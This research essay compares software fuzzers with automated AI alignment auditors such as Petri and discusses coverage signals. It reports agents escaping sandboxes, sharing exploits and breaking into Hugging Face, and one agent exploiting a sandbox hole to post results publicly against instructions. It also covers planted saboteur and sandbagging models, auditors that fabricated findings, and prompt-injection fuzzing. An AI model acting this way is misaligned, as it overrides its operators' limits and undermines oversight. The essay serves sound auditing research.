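# Using fuzzing methods to guide automated alignment auditing agents

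## How fuzzers search and how automated auditors work

Fuzzing tests software by running it on very large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. The name comes from FUZZ, a random testing tool that Miller and colleagues built in the early 1990s to test the reliability of UNIX programs. Modern fuzzers are less random. The best-known kind, the coverage-guided fuzzer, measures which parts of a program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and alters those to make its next inputs.

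Automated alignment auditing is much younger than fuzzing. An alignment audit looks for ways a language model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. In an automated audit, a second language model (the auditor) invents a situation, plays the user, and converses with the model under test (the target). A third model (the judge) then reads the transcript and scores it for misbehavior. Rosu and Wang (2026) write in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that frontier developers increasingly rely on such systems before deploying a model, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

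Fuzzers and auditors face a similar problem: nobody can try every input, and the failures that matter may be rare. Fuzzers got much better at this once they began to measure where they had already been. Whether auditors would explore more systematically if they did the same is the question here. (Some AI researchers also use "fuzzing" for adding random noise to a model's weights or activations, which is a different technique; here the word always has its software-testing sense.)

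### The fuzzing loop

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out the loop using AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the fuzzer that made the method popular after its release in 2013. It runs like this:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from its corpus, the store of inputs worth building on. At the start this holds a few sample files from the user, or a single empty file.
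2. It decides how many variants to make from that input. This number is the input's energy.
3. It makes a variant by mutation: flipping bits, adding small numbers, inserting boundary values, deleting or inserting blocks.
4. It runs the program on the variant and records which branches of the code executed.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the variant as a finding.
6. If the program survives but the run took a new branch, the variant joins the corpus. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.

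The fuzzer then makes the next variant and repeats the process until time runs out. A crash at step 5 is only a *potential* bug, and *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) describes the fuzzer as reporting it for human inspection.

AFL determines whether an input has done something new by recording the transitions it causes between blocks of code. It assigns each block a random number and inserts a few instructions at every branch point of the program. When execution passes from block A to block B, these instructions combine the two numbers into an address in a small table and add one to the counter there. AFL can therefore distinguish the route A-B-C-D-E from A-B-D-C-E, even though both visit the same five blocks. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of AFL's internals that the maintainers of its successor now call outdated, explains that security flaws have more to do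 with unexpected transitions than with merely reaching a new block.

AFL also deliberately ignores many differences between runs. It sorts the counts into coarse buckets, so it treats a block running twice instead of once as new behavior, but not a loop running 48 times instead of 47. It also discards an input whose overall route is unique if every transition in that route has appeared before. This keeps trivial variations from swelling the corpus, which for most programs grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries. The problem is worse for a coverage signal in audits, because two conversations with a language model will rarely match word for word, and a naive signal would count every one as new.

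Testers classify fuzzers by how much information about the program's internals they use. A black-box fuzzer runs the program and observes only crashes (*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*, 2026), so it cannot tell which non-crashing inputs got further than others. A white-box fuzzer analyzes the code and solves for an input that makes the program take a chosen branch. AFL, a grey-box fuzzer, gets a record of the branches taken in each run but does not analyze the code.

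White-box fuzzing isn't clearly better than other kinds, because solving for each input takes time. Even the most effective technique does worse than random guessing if each test takes too long to generate. Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast, their improved version of AFL, with the white-box tool KLEE on KLEE's own benchmark. KLEE reached six of nine known errors sooner, but AFLFast found five bugs that KLEE missed and covered 82% of the code on average, against KLEE's 78%. Auditors face the same tradeoff between the quality of a test and the time it takes to make, because they reason at length about each one.

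### Why feedback helps

A program might crash on exactly one four-character input, "bad!". It checks the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one. Each character is one byte with 256 possible values, so there are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A black-box fuzzer that guesses whole strings needs about that many tries on average.

Now give the fuzzer the branch record. Suppose that each mutation picks one of the four positions at random and puts a random byte there. Starting from "good", the chance of getting a "b" in front is

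1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024,

so it takes 1,024 tries on average to produce "bood". That string is still harmless, but it has taken a branch that no earlier input took, and the fuzzer keeps it. Another 1,024 tries or so turn "bood" into "baod", the next 1,024 give "badd", and the last 1,024 give "bad!". The total is 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries, about a million times fewer than blind guessing. Many mutations along the way undo a correct letter, but that costs only the one try, because the parent string stays in the corpus.

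The figure of 4,096 tries assumes that the fuzzer always works on the most advanced string and moves on as soon as it succeeds. Böhme and colleagues also analyze a fuzzer that always makes 65,536 variants of each stored input before it turns to the next. This fuzzer needs about 262,000 tries, many of them wasted, but blind guessing needs 16,000 times as many.

All of this depends on the program checking one character at a time. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of course notes on software testing, rewrites the example so that the program compares all four bytes in a single step. This leaves only two routes through the code, one for "bad!" and one for everything else. Because "bood" now takes the same route as "good", the fuzzer doesn't keep it, and the guided search does no better than the blind one. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors with fuzzers, describes newer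 tools that restore the missing steps by splitting a multi-byte comparison into single-byte ones. This fix doesn't carry over to a language model, which has no such comparison in its code to split.

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, reports that feedback-guided input generation substantially outperforms random exploration at finding vulnerabilities. The AFL documentation compares blind and coverage-guided fuzzing on GNU patch, a UNIX tool that applies lists of edits to files. Starting from a dummy text file that exercised 163 transitions, blind fuzzing reached 265, while fuzzing with AFL's full coverage signal reached 2,597.

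A second experiment in the same document started from a valid list of edits and used only simple sequential mutations. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 transitions, while AFL reached 2,040, about 45% more, and found the only crash. The exact ratios are weak evidence because the starting file and the mutations changed together, the tool's own author took the measurements, and only one program was tested. Still, a good starting file plausibly leaves less for the guidance to discover, and auditors usually start from very good material.

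### How an audit runs in Petri

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. Anthropic has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short text describing what the auditor should investigate. In one built-in seed, the auditor plays a user who is near the start of a manic episode and does not realize it, and tests whether the target will go along with irrational or destructive plans.

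The auditor has to create everything else from that paragraph. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor first plans the scenario, then writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a deployed model receives before any user message), declares the tools the scenario needs, and sends an opening message. In the manic-episode case, the user, after two days without sleep, might announce a plan to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The target replies, the auditor reads the reply and writes the next message, and this repeats until the auditor ends the conversation or the conversation reaches the turn limit.

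The tools are usually simulated. When the target calls one to read a file or send an email, no code runs, and the auditor makes up a plausible result and returns it. This lets Petri place a target inside a company, a laboratory or a bank without anyone building a working environment. The target receives only the system message, the conversation and the tool descriptions, not the seed or the auditor's plan.

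The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The target then has no record of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does. Suppose the target answers the Nevada message by urging the user to talk to someone they trust. The auditor can go back, leave out the savings account, ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead, and see whether the target now plans the route without hesitating. This is the closest thing in Petri to a fuzzer's mutation, because the auditor keeps the starting state fixed, changes one thing, and compares the results.

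When the conversation ends, the judge reads the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension in a list, with a written justification that cites specific messages. Some dimensions concern the target, such as unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user without being asked to). Others concern the audit itself, including whether the auditor ran a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and how realistic the setup looked. Meridian Labs tells users to check the audit-quality scores before trusting the others.

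For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran it on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, on topics including deception, sycophancy, self-preservation, power-seeking and cooperation with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behavior, slightly below GPT-5's, but its speculation about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional and wrote that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many possible edge cases.

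The same release included a case study that resembles careful mutation by hand. Some targets, acting as agents inside invented organizations, had tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers removed one factor at a time from that scenario. Removing the target's explicit freedom to act on its own reduced the behavior most, with GPT-5's mean score falling from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. Removing the complicity of the organization's leaders or making the wrongdoing harmless also lowered scores, but by smaller and more variable amounts. In one harmless version, a company dumped clean water into the ocean, and some models still tried to report it.

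Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and measures to make scenarios look less like tests. Two auditor models each ran every seed once against each target, producing 362 transcripts per target. In May 2026, Anthropic passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover came with Petri 3.0, which separates the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently.

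Two companion tools extend Petri. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside real coding-agent software such as Claude Code, using the software's system prompt and tool definitions, although the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* generates seeds from a general description of a behavior. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the standard package now has over 170 seeds, 38 judging dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns per audit.

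### The two side by side

| | Coverage-guided fuzzer (AFL) | Automated audit (Petri) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A file or string of bytes | A seed instruction, which the auditor expands into a system message, tools and a conversation |
| Mutation | Small random edits, blind to meaning | Rollback and rephrasing within an audit; people revise seeds between audits |
| Coverage | Transitions between blocks of code, with rough counts | None |
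| Corpus | Every input that reached something new, usually 1,000 to 10,000 | A library of 170+ seeds that does not grow during a run |
| Energy | Variants per stored input, set by a schedule | Repeats per seed, which the user sets in advance |
| Oracle | A crash | The judge's scores, then a human reader |
| Cost per run | About a thousandth of a second | Up to 30 turns from two models, plus the judge |

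In fuzzing terms, Petri is a black-box tool with an unusually intelligent input generator. Within an audit, the auditor reads every reply and adjusts. But Petri runs its seeds in parallel, and what one audit finds has no effect on what the others try. People supply the feedback between audits instead. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise, which is the fuzzing loop with a researcher doing steps 1, 3 and 6.

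To automate those steps, an auditor first needs an equivalent of the fuzzer's branch record, and the field has not agreed on one. Audit logs provide the raw material. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a log holds the full transcript, the auditor's tool calls, the branches from every rollback and the judge's scores. But auditors still lack a rule for when two transcripts count as the same, one as crude and useful as AFL's rule that 47 loops and 48 loops are the same.

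Audits are also hard to repeat. AFL runs each new corpus entry several times to check that it follows the same path every time. An auditor, however, improvises. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, a LessWrong post, objects that Petri's auditor invents different environment data and user replies on each run, which makes repetitions of a scenario hard to compare. The designer of a coverage-guided auditor would have to choose whether to store the seed instruction in the corpus, which may never produce the same conversation again, or the whole recorded conversation, which leaves less room for variation.

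Automated auditors also lack a clear-cut signal like a crash, and rely instead on a judge's graded score, such as a 4 or a 6. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores, because judges are not perfectly calibrated. Unlike a search for crashes, a search for high scores can also reward unsupported findings. When Rosu and Wang trained auditors with simple rewards, including a concern score from Petri, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

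AFL is also much faster than Petri. Böhme and colleagues put AFL's speed at about 80,000 variants a minute. A full default run of Petri, 170-odd audits, typically takes a few hours. If it takes three, Petri completes roughly one audit a minute, with many running at once. At these rates, AFL would take about three seconds to make the 4,096 tries in the four-byte example. Petri would take nearly three days to run the same number of audits, which is about 24 full runs of the seed library. More money buys more audits in parallel, but only up to the providers' rate limits.

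The comparison slightly understates what the auditor can do, since 30 turns of reasoning can accomplish more than one random byte from a fuzzer. Still, a coverage-guided auditor can't try thousands of blind variants of each stored item, as a fuzzer does. Every variant has to be a good one, and the coverage signal has to improve the search enough to justify its use within hundreds of runs.

Guidance works when a search can detect partial progress toward a failure, as the four-byte program shows. The whistleblowing study is mildly encouraging here, since removing one ingredient often lowered the scores without bringing them to zero. A search that had found only some of the ingredients might therefore have detected that it was getting closer. But the researchers were working backward from a scenario that already produced the behavior. A model that misbehaves only when several conditions hold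 together, and looks ordinary until then, would give a search no sign of partial progress, just like the program that compares all four bytes at once.

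## What auditors find and miss without coverage feedback

The baseline for judging a coverage-guided auditor is to run each seed instruction from a fixed list a few times and read the highest-scoring transcripts. Petri works this way by default, so its auditor starts each audit with no information from earlier ones. Repetition still finds a good deal, and a short formula shows how much.

### The arithmetic of repetition

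Suppose a behavior appears in any single audit with probability p. One audit misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed for a given level of confidence. For 95% confidence, this is about 3/p when p is small.

| Chance per audit | Audits for an 80% chance of seeing it | Audits for a 95% chance |
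|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 16,094 | 29,956 |

Petri 2.0's 362 transcripts per target give only a 30% chance of catching a behavior with a p of 0.1%. At roughly one audit a minute, 2,995 audits would take about 50 hours, which is feasible for a large developer. The number of audits in the bottom row would take almost three weeks.

We can write p as s × r, where s is the share of audits that put the target in a scenario where the behavior can happen, and r is the chance that the target misbehaves once it is there. A p of 0.1% could mean that every audit sets up the right scenario and the target misbehaves in one run out of a thousand. It could also mean that only one audit in a hundred sets up the right scenario, where the target misbehaves one time in ten. Independent sampling needs 2,995 audits in both cases, but s depends on the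 auditor, so a better search can raise it in the second case.

### Reproducing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated sandboxes. Some agents found a shared package server, used it to trade messages and exploits, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers.

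Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, asked whether alignment testing could have foreseen this. They reduced the incident to four behaviors:

1. An agent with an impossible task attacks the package server to get internet access, and leaves test files there.
2. An agent notices other agents' files and posts a request for help.
3. An agent that has seen such requests posts working exploits.
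4. An agent uses a posted exploit to reach the answers on Hugging Face's servers.

They first built an environment by hand for each behavior and ran each model in it 64 times. Every run started in a suitable scenario, so these runs measure only r. In the first environment, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 attacked the package server in all 64 runs and left files on it in 7 (about 11%). At that rate, 26 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. GLM 5.2 raised concerns about hacking in only 2 runs, but about fabricating data in 47.

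It was hard to get any model to ask for help. Models varied a lot in how often they shared exploits. GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2% of runs, while GLM 5.3 did so in 92% and often shared the exploit afterward. A rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

The environments were simpler than the real ones, and the other agents were scripted. In the second environment, some targets broke into the sandbox service, downloaded the source code, read the scoring function and concluded that asking for help would raise their score. Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs.

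An automated auditor built on Petri then attempted the same task. GLM 5.2 served as both auditor and target, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. The auditor received a high-level description of one behavior and had to invent the scenario itself, so its success rate depends on both s and r. Independent audits eventually produced all four behaviors, but some behaviors took many more trials than others. Requests for help had the lowest success rate and accounted for most of the total cost.

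To reduce the compute needed, Slocum and colleagues ran the audits in waves. Before each new wave, a reviewer (GLM 5.2 again) read the previous one and proposed ideas for the auditors to try. This cut the compute needed for an 80% chance of eliciting a request for help by a factor of 2.2. A reduction of that size would bring 161 audits down to about 73.

That gain is useful but far smaller than the million-fold gain in the four-byte example, and it rests on one behavior and one model in both roles. The reviewer reads transcripts and suggests things to try, without measuring coverage. A coverage signal is probably worth building only if it beats this much simpler kind of feedback.

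The reviewer's ideas plausibly helped because small details of the scenario matter so much. In the hand-built environment, the rate of requests depended strongly on which notes other agents had already left. It also rose greatly when the researchers added one line to the system prompt telling the target that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) isolates one such detail, a single configuration line. When the line listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed posted requests for it. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. When the line listed a package mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted. The 35 agents read each other's posts, so the 11 requests may not be independent. Zero out of 70 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, but the gap is still large.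 A behavior can be common in one scenario and nearly absent in a close variant, so an auditor that reruns only the second will usually miss it.

### Searching for planted behaviors

Slocum and colleagues told their auditor what to look for. In July 2025, Anthropic published tests of three auditing agents, two of which were not told. Its researchers planted misbehaviors in the targets so that they could score the agents.

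The investigator agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations. The target had a hidden goal and had been trained to keep it secret. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs, and its fixation on early hypotheses was a recurring problem. To address this, Anthropic added an outer loop that ran many of these agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

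For comparison, the formula gives a 43% chance of at least one success in four independent runs at 13%. If the outer loop pooled more than four runs, as "many" suggests, it probably missed some correct answers among the wrong ones, and running more agents only helps if there is a way to tell them apart.

The evaluation agent had an easier task. It received a description of a behavior and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly separated models with the behavior from models without it. The failures clustered in a few subtle or rare behaviors. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* names three: self-promotion, research sandbagging (deliberately doing research tasks badly) and hard-coding test cases (writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem).

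Anthropic's third agent, the breadth-first red-teamer, is the most like an ordinary Petri run. It held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, without targeting a particular behavior, and found seven of ten planted behaviors. It also produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a person had to review. According to VentureBeat, it struggled with the same kinds of behavior as the evaluation agent.

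These hard cases probably don't all have the same cause. An auditor won't see hard-coded test cases unless it sets a programming task with tests, and most open-ended conversations never get there. Better exploration could help with that, but not with sandbagging, which can stay hidden even when the auditor sets the right research task, because deliberately poor work looks much like an honest mistake.

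Anthropic lists some reasons for caution about these numbers. The researchers developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal model they tested it on, planted behaviors may not resemble natural ones, and the agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't.

A later experiment used Anthropic's production settings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to classify the five models as saboteurs or benign, and got all five right.

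The automated auditor on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, and the summaries and scores of individual transcripts nearly always reflected it. But the overall report left it out, and the two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in scattered ways that worsened their own averages. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well aligned as the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

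The search produced transcripts that exposed the two saboteurs, but the average scores obscured them. The researcher caught them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one by one. A coverage signal would not have helped with these two models, and a guided search that brings in a wider mix of odd transcripts could even make averages harder to interpret.

### When people get suggestions from agents

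None of these experiments directly measures how widely an audit explores, but a study of human auditors does. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, in varying order. One AI agent proposed attacks, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted reports.

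With help, the average student tried 3.3 distinct attack strategies instead of 2.5, and 3.1 product categories instead of 2.5. The number of failure types per student rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.6. The students also sent 25% more messages with help (310 against 248). Much of the extra variety may come from those extra messages, since each one is another chance to try a new strategy.

Even without suggestions, the 71 students, working without coordination, had together covered every attack strategy and failure type on the researchers' list, so the suggestions added no new categories for the group as a whole. Guiding an auditor with a list of categories may have the same limitation, because a full set of audits resembles the group more than it resembles one student.

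Trying each strategy once is a weak test, though. Without help, only two students tried to extract private information from the assistant. If each made one attempt, at the unaided success rate of about 4%, the chance of at least one success was about 8%. With help, each strategy was tried by at least four students, and the median number of students per strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. The suggestions shifted effort from popular strategies to neglected ones. A coverage-guided auditor could do the same by counting the attempts in each category instead of only checking whether there was one.

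Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, while six described being anchored by them, including one who noticed that their own prompts had started to follow a similar style. One of the four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed separately also worried that generated attacks can "converge upon averages".

The share of attacks that students judged successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help, but the attacks themselves may not have become three times better. Before the students judged the assisted exchanges, the flagging agent had marked 89% of them as failures. When it flagged an exchange, the students chose the same failure category 96% of the time.

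### Three reasons for a miss

An audit can miss a behavior because it has too few runs (r is small), because its runs repeat one another (s is small), or because nobody thought of the right type of scenario (s is zero).

When the auditor sets up the right scenario but the target happens to behave well, the problem is too few runs, and the remedy is to run that seed more times. Treutlein and colleagues' 2,100 transcripts include only three per seed. If only one seed can trigger a behavior, and does so in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing it in three runs is 27%.

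Coverage feedback could make this worse. AFL discards an input that follows a known path, which is sensible for a program that does the same thing every time. But a language model can behave well in a scenario nine times and badly the tenth. A search that copied AFL's rule would mark the scenario as explored after the first good run. Coverage could still help indirectly by revealing that a close variant of the scenario makes the target behave differently, as the message-board line did, but only if the signal can detect such small differences.

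Coverage feedback helps most when an auditor repeats itself. Suppose an auditor could build ten kinds of scenario from its seeds but favors some of them, and only 1% of its audits use the kind in which the target misbehaves. If the target misbehaves in one in ten of those, p is 0.1% and the auditor needs 2,995 audits for a 95% chance of a finding. A search that tracked which kinds it had tried and spread its audits evenly over all ten would raise s from 1% to 10% and need only 299 audits. The example generously assumes that the signal can tell the ten kinds apart, but the gain comes only from varying the scenarios and doesn't require any partial progress toward the failure.

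Repeating an audit doesn't help if nobody thought of the scenario type and the auditor never stumbles on it. The Hugging Face incident was close to this case. Slocum and colleagues write that standard alignment tests don't measure most of the four behaviors, and that their own hand-built reproduction succeeded only because they knew what they were looking for. Their auditor also got a description of each behavior, so the experiment shows that automated audits can find such behaviors once somebody has identified them. According to a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, tools like Petri investigate scenarios that people seed and "don't find novel categories of issues themselves".

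An auditor can find behavior that hardly anyone would have thought to list. Anthropic credits its red-teaming agent with surfacing one example, the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude 4. But an auditor's habits limit what it finds. Treutlein and colleagues' audit never included a prompt asking one of the saboteur models to complete a sentence about its next deployment. When somebody tried this, the model wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

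People sometimes think of a situation but don't test it. The Foretellix CTO Blog's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) describes another OpenAI incident, in which an agent was told to post its results only to an internal Slack, but its benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub. The agent spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

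OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, covers such conflicts. The blog's author, who helped create a coverage-based method for testing chips and self-driving cars, counted the public test prompts for each rule. The general rule about whose instructions take priority had 47 prompts. The clause about authority that users implicitly delegate to outside material had none, and neither did the rules on confirming before an irreversible action. The count excludes the internal tests that OpenAI says it uses to measure agentic behavior, so the real gap may be smaller.

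A table showing which tests cover which rules would have exposed that gap before any audit ran, with very little effort. But such a table only works for situations that somebody has already written down. Fuzzers largely avoid this limit because a program's branches exist whether or not the tester thought of them, and AFL records a new branch without needing a description of what it means. The nearest equivalent for an agent may be a record of its actions. The first write to a shared package server would appear as new in that record even if no list of bad behaviors mentioned package servers.

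## Tool calls and environment states as coverage

A language model agent acts by calling tools. To read a file or send an email, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments (which file, which recipient), and the surrounding software carries it out. A log of these calls is easy to collect and shows what the target did, regardless of the reasons it gave. An auditor could also record what the calls changed, such as the contents of files or a database. Either record could serve as a measure of coverage, as AFL's branch table does in a fuzzer.

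### Why branch coverage says little about an agent

Using AFL's signal unchanged would be simpler. A fuzzer can count the branches in an agent's harness, the ordinary program that feeds the model its context and executes its tool calls.

But the model makes the decisions, not the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of harness code, a loop that takes each tool call from the model's reply, looks up the tool's name in a table and runs the matching function. The loop runs the same lines whether the model chooses to read a to-do list or a colleague's passwords. The difference arises inside the model, which performs much the same arithmetic on every input and so has no useful branches to count.

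Branch coverage measures how well tests exercise the harness, the software around the model. Xiong and colleagues found that developers' tests for ten widely used agents covered on average only 41% of the branches that depend on model output. Their test generator found 122 harness bugs. Those bugs are worth fixing, but alignment auditors are looking for failures of the model rather than the harness.

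### Feedback from tool calls

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, replaced branches with tool calls. (The team includes Böhme, who co-wrote the AFLFast paper.) VeriGrey tests agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The search looks for hidden instructions that work:

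1. It starts with one plain injected instruction for each of the attacker's goals, runs the agent on each, and logs the sequence of tool calls.
2. It picks a stored instruction, and a task-aware mutator (a language model that takes the user's task into account) writes a variant.
3. It runs the agent on the variant and logs the tool calls again.
4. If the agent carries out the attacker's goal, the search saves the variant as a finding.
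5. If the attack fails but the sequence of tool calls is new, the variant joins the corpus. Otherwise the search discards it.

The energy rule gives a stored instruction one variant for calling a new tool, one for a new transition between tools, and one for a new overall sequence. The instruction therefore gets at most three variants before the search moves on, which suits a setting where each run is expensive. VeriGrey also keeps more than AFL, which discards a new route if every transition in it is old.

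Zhang and colleagues evaluated VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, messaging, travel and banking tools. They ran 97 campaigns, one for each user task, with up to 100 agent runs in each. A campaign had 8.7 attacker goals on average, so each goal got about 11 runs. GPT-4.1 was both the mutator and the agent under test, and a human-written check determined whether the agent had carried out each goal. The table gives the percentage of goals that each version achieved.

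| Version | Easy goals | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| Without tool-call feedback | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 59.6 |
| Without task-aware mutation | 60.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 44.0 |
| Black-box baseline | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 37.7 |

Removing the feedback lowered the success rate by 11.1 points overall and by 21.7 points on hard goals, where the rate halved. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to length, since hard goals usually take more steps and the feedback favors inputs that produce long sequences. That is plausible, but the difficulty grades are only a rough guide to length. AgentDojo also bases them on the sensitivity of the action, and the full version did better on hard goals than on medium ones.

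Removing the task-aware mutator reduced performance far more than removing the feedback did, so someone with limited time to build an auditor should probably work on the quality of the variants first.

This is the most direct evidence that a coverage signal helps test language model agents, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat campaigns, so the effect of chance is unknown. The full version also shows the mutator which tools the agent called after the previous attempt. The version without feedback uses no information from tool calls, so its mutator may have lost this record too. If so, part of the 11.1 points comes from a language model reading what happened and adjusting, as the reviewer did in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, rather than from the rule about new sequences.

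### How finely to code a run

A designer who uses tool calls has to decide how much of each call to count. Suppose that the target is an office assistant with four tools: `list_files`, `read_file`, `write_file` and `send_email`. The user asks it to add up the spring expenses and email the total to a manager. In run A, the target makes five calls:

`list_files` (expenses) → `read_file` (march.csv) → `read_file` (april.csv) → `write_file` (total.txt) → `send_email` (manager)

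Run B is the same except that the target calls its output file sum.txt. In run C, it saves a running total after each month. In run D, it writes to april.csv instead of total.txt, changing the company's record to hide an overspend, and then emails the manager. The next table shows what would count as new under each coding if the runs happened in this order.

| Run | Tool name | Transition | Name plus arguments |
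|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary run | 4 new tools | 4 new transitions | New |
| B: different file name | Nothing new | Nothing new | New |
| C: running total | Nothing new | 1 new (write, then read) | New |
| D: falsified record | Nothing new | Nothing new | New |

Coding by tool name reaches 100% coverage after a single run, so the search would keep no later runs. Coding by transitions takes longer to reach full coverage, since four tools allow 16 ordered pairs. But it counts the harmless run C as new and misses run D, in which the target calls the same tools in the same order as in run A. Coding by names plus arguments detects run D, but it counts run B as equally new. The text of an email is also an argument, so the search would keep almost every run, which amounts to unguided sampling.

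Coarse signals saturate in real systems too. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer for groups of cooperating agents and tests it on 16 applications. The fuzzer, also called FLARE, has a language model list the behaviors each agent should show and then counts which ones appear. It triggered all of the expected behaviors, but so did LLM-Fuzzer, a simpler tool that only varied the user's input. FLARE reported 61 failures and LLM-Fuzzer reported six, but this difference is weak evidence about coverage because FLARE looked for many kinds of failure and LLM-Fuzzer could detect only crashes. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the tests use, and warns that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as varied use of it.

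VeriGrey's logger uses fine-grained labels that include each call's tool name and arguments. If the search compares whole labels, reading a second file counts as calling a new tool, so most variants pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues did not test a coarser label. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) found that neither tool names alone nor a more detailed signature performed consistently better.

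A compromise is to sort arguments into a few classes, much as AFL sorts loop counts into buckets. The auditor could distinguish between files that the target was given and files that it made itself, and between recipients the user named and everyone else. The four tools then become eight kinds of call:

- listing files
- reading a given file, or one of the target's own
- writing a new file, changing one of its own, or changing a given one
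- emailing a named recipient, or someone else

Runs A and B now look identical, while run D stands out because it is the first to change a given file. The search still keeps run C, which takes few extra resources. Eight kinds of call allow 64 transitions, which a search could plausibly explore in a few hundred audits.

Somebody has to choose these classes, but they can do so without having to imagine the misbehavior, because the classes describe objects in the environment. Classes can also be based on permissions. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts allowed tools, restricted tools and delegation between agents separately. *Skill Coverage* (2026) has a language model read each run and label which constraints from a list the run exercised. The paper first checks such labels against those of two human annotators. This labeling is more flexible than sorting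 by file or recipient, but the signal depends on a model's judgment, which can vary or be wrong. No method is standard yet, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls coverage of an agent's whole course of action an open problem.

### Recording the state of the environment

Tool names are nearly useless as a measure of coverage when an agent does everything through a command shell, because reading a log and deleting it are both calls to the same tool. An auditor can instead record the state of the environment after the calls.

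*When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ASA-Fuzz, a fuzzer that uses states as its signal. The paper tests it on a chess program from a hacking contest, not on a language model. The program contains a memory bug that only a particular series of legal moves can trigger. AFL-style mutations rarely reach the bug because flipping a few bits in a list of moves usually makes the list illegal.

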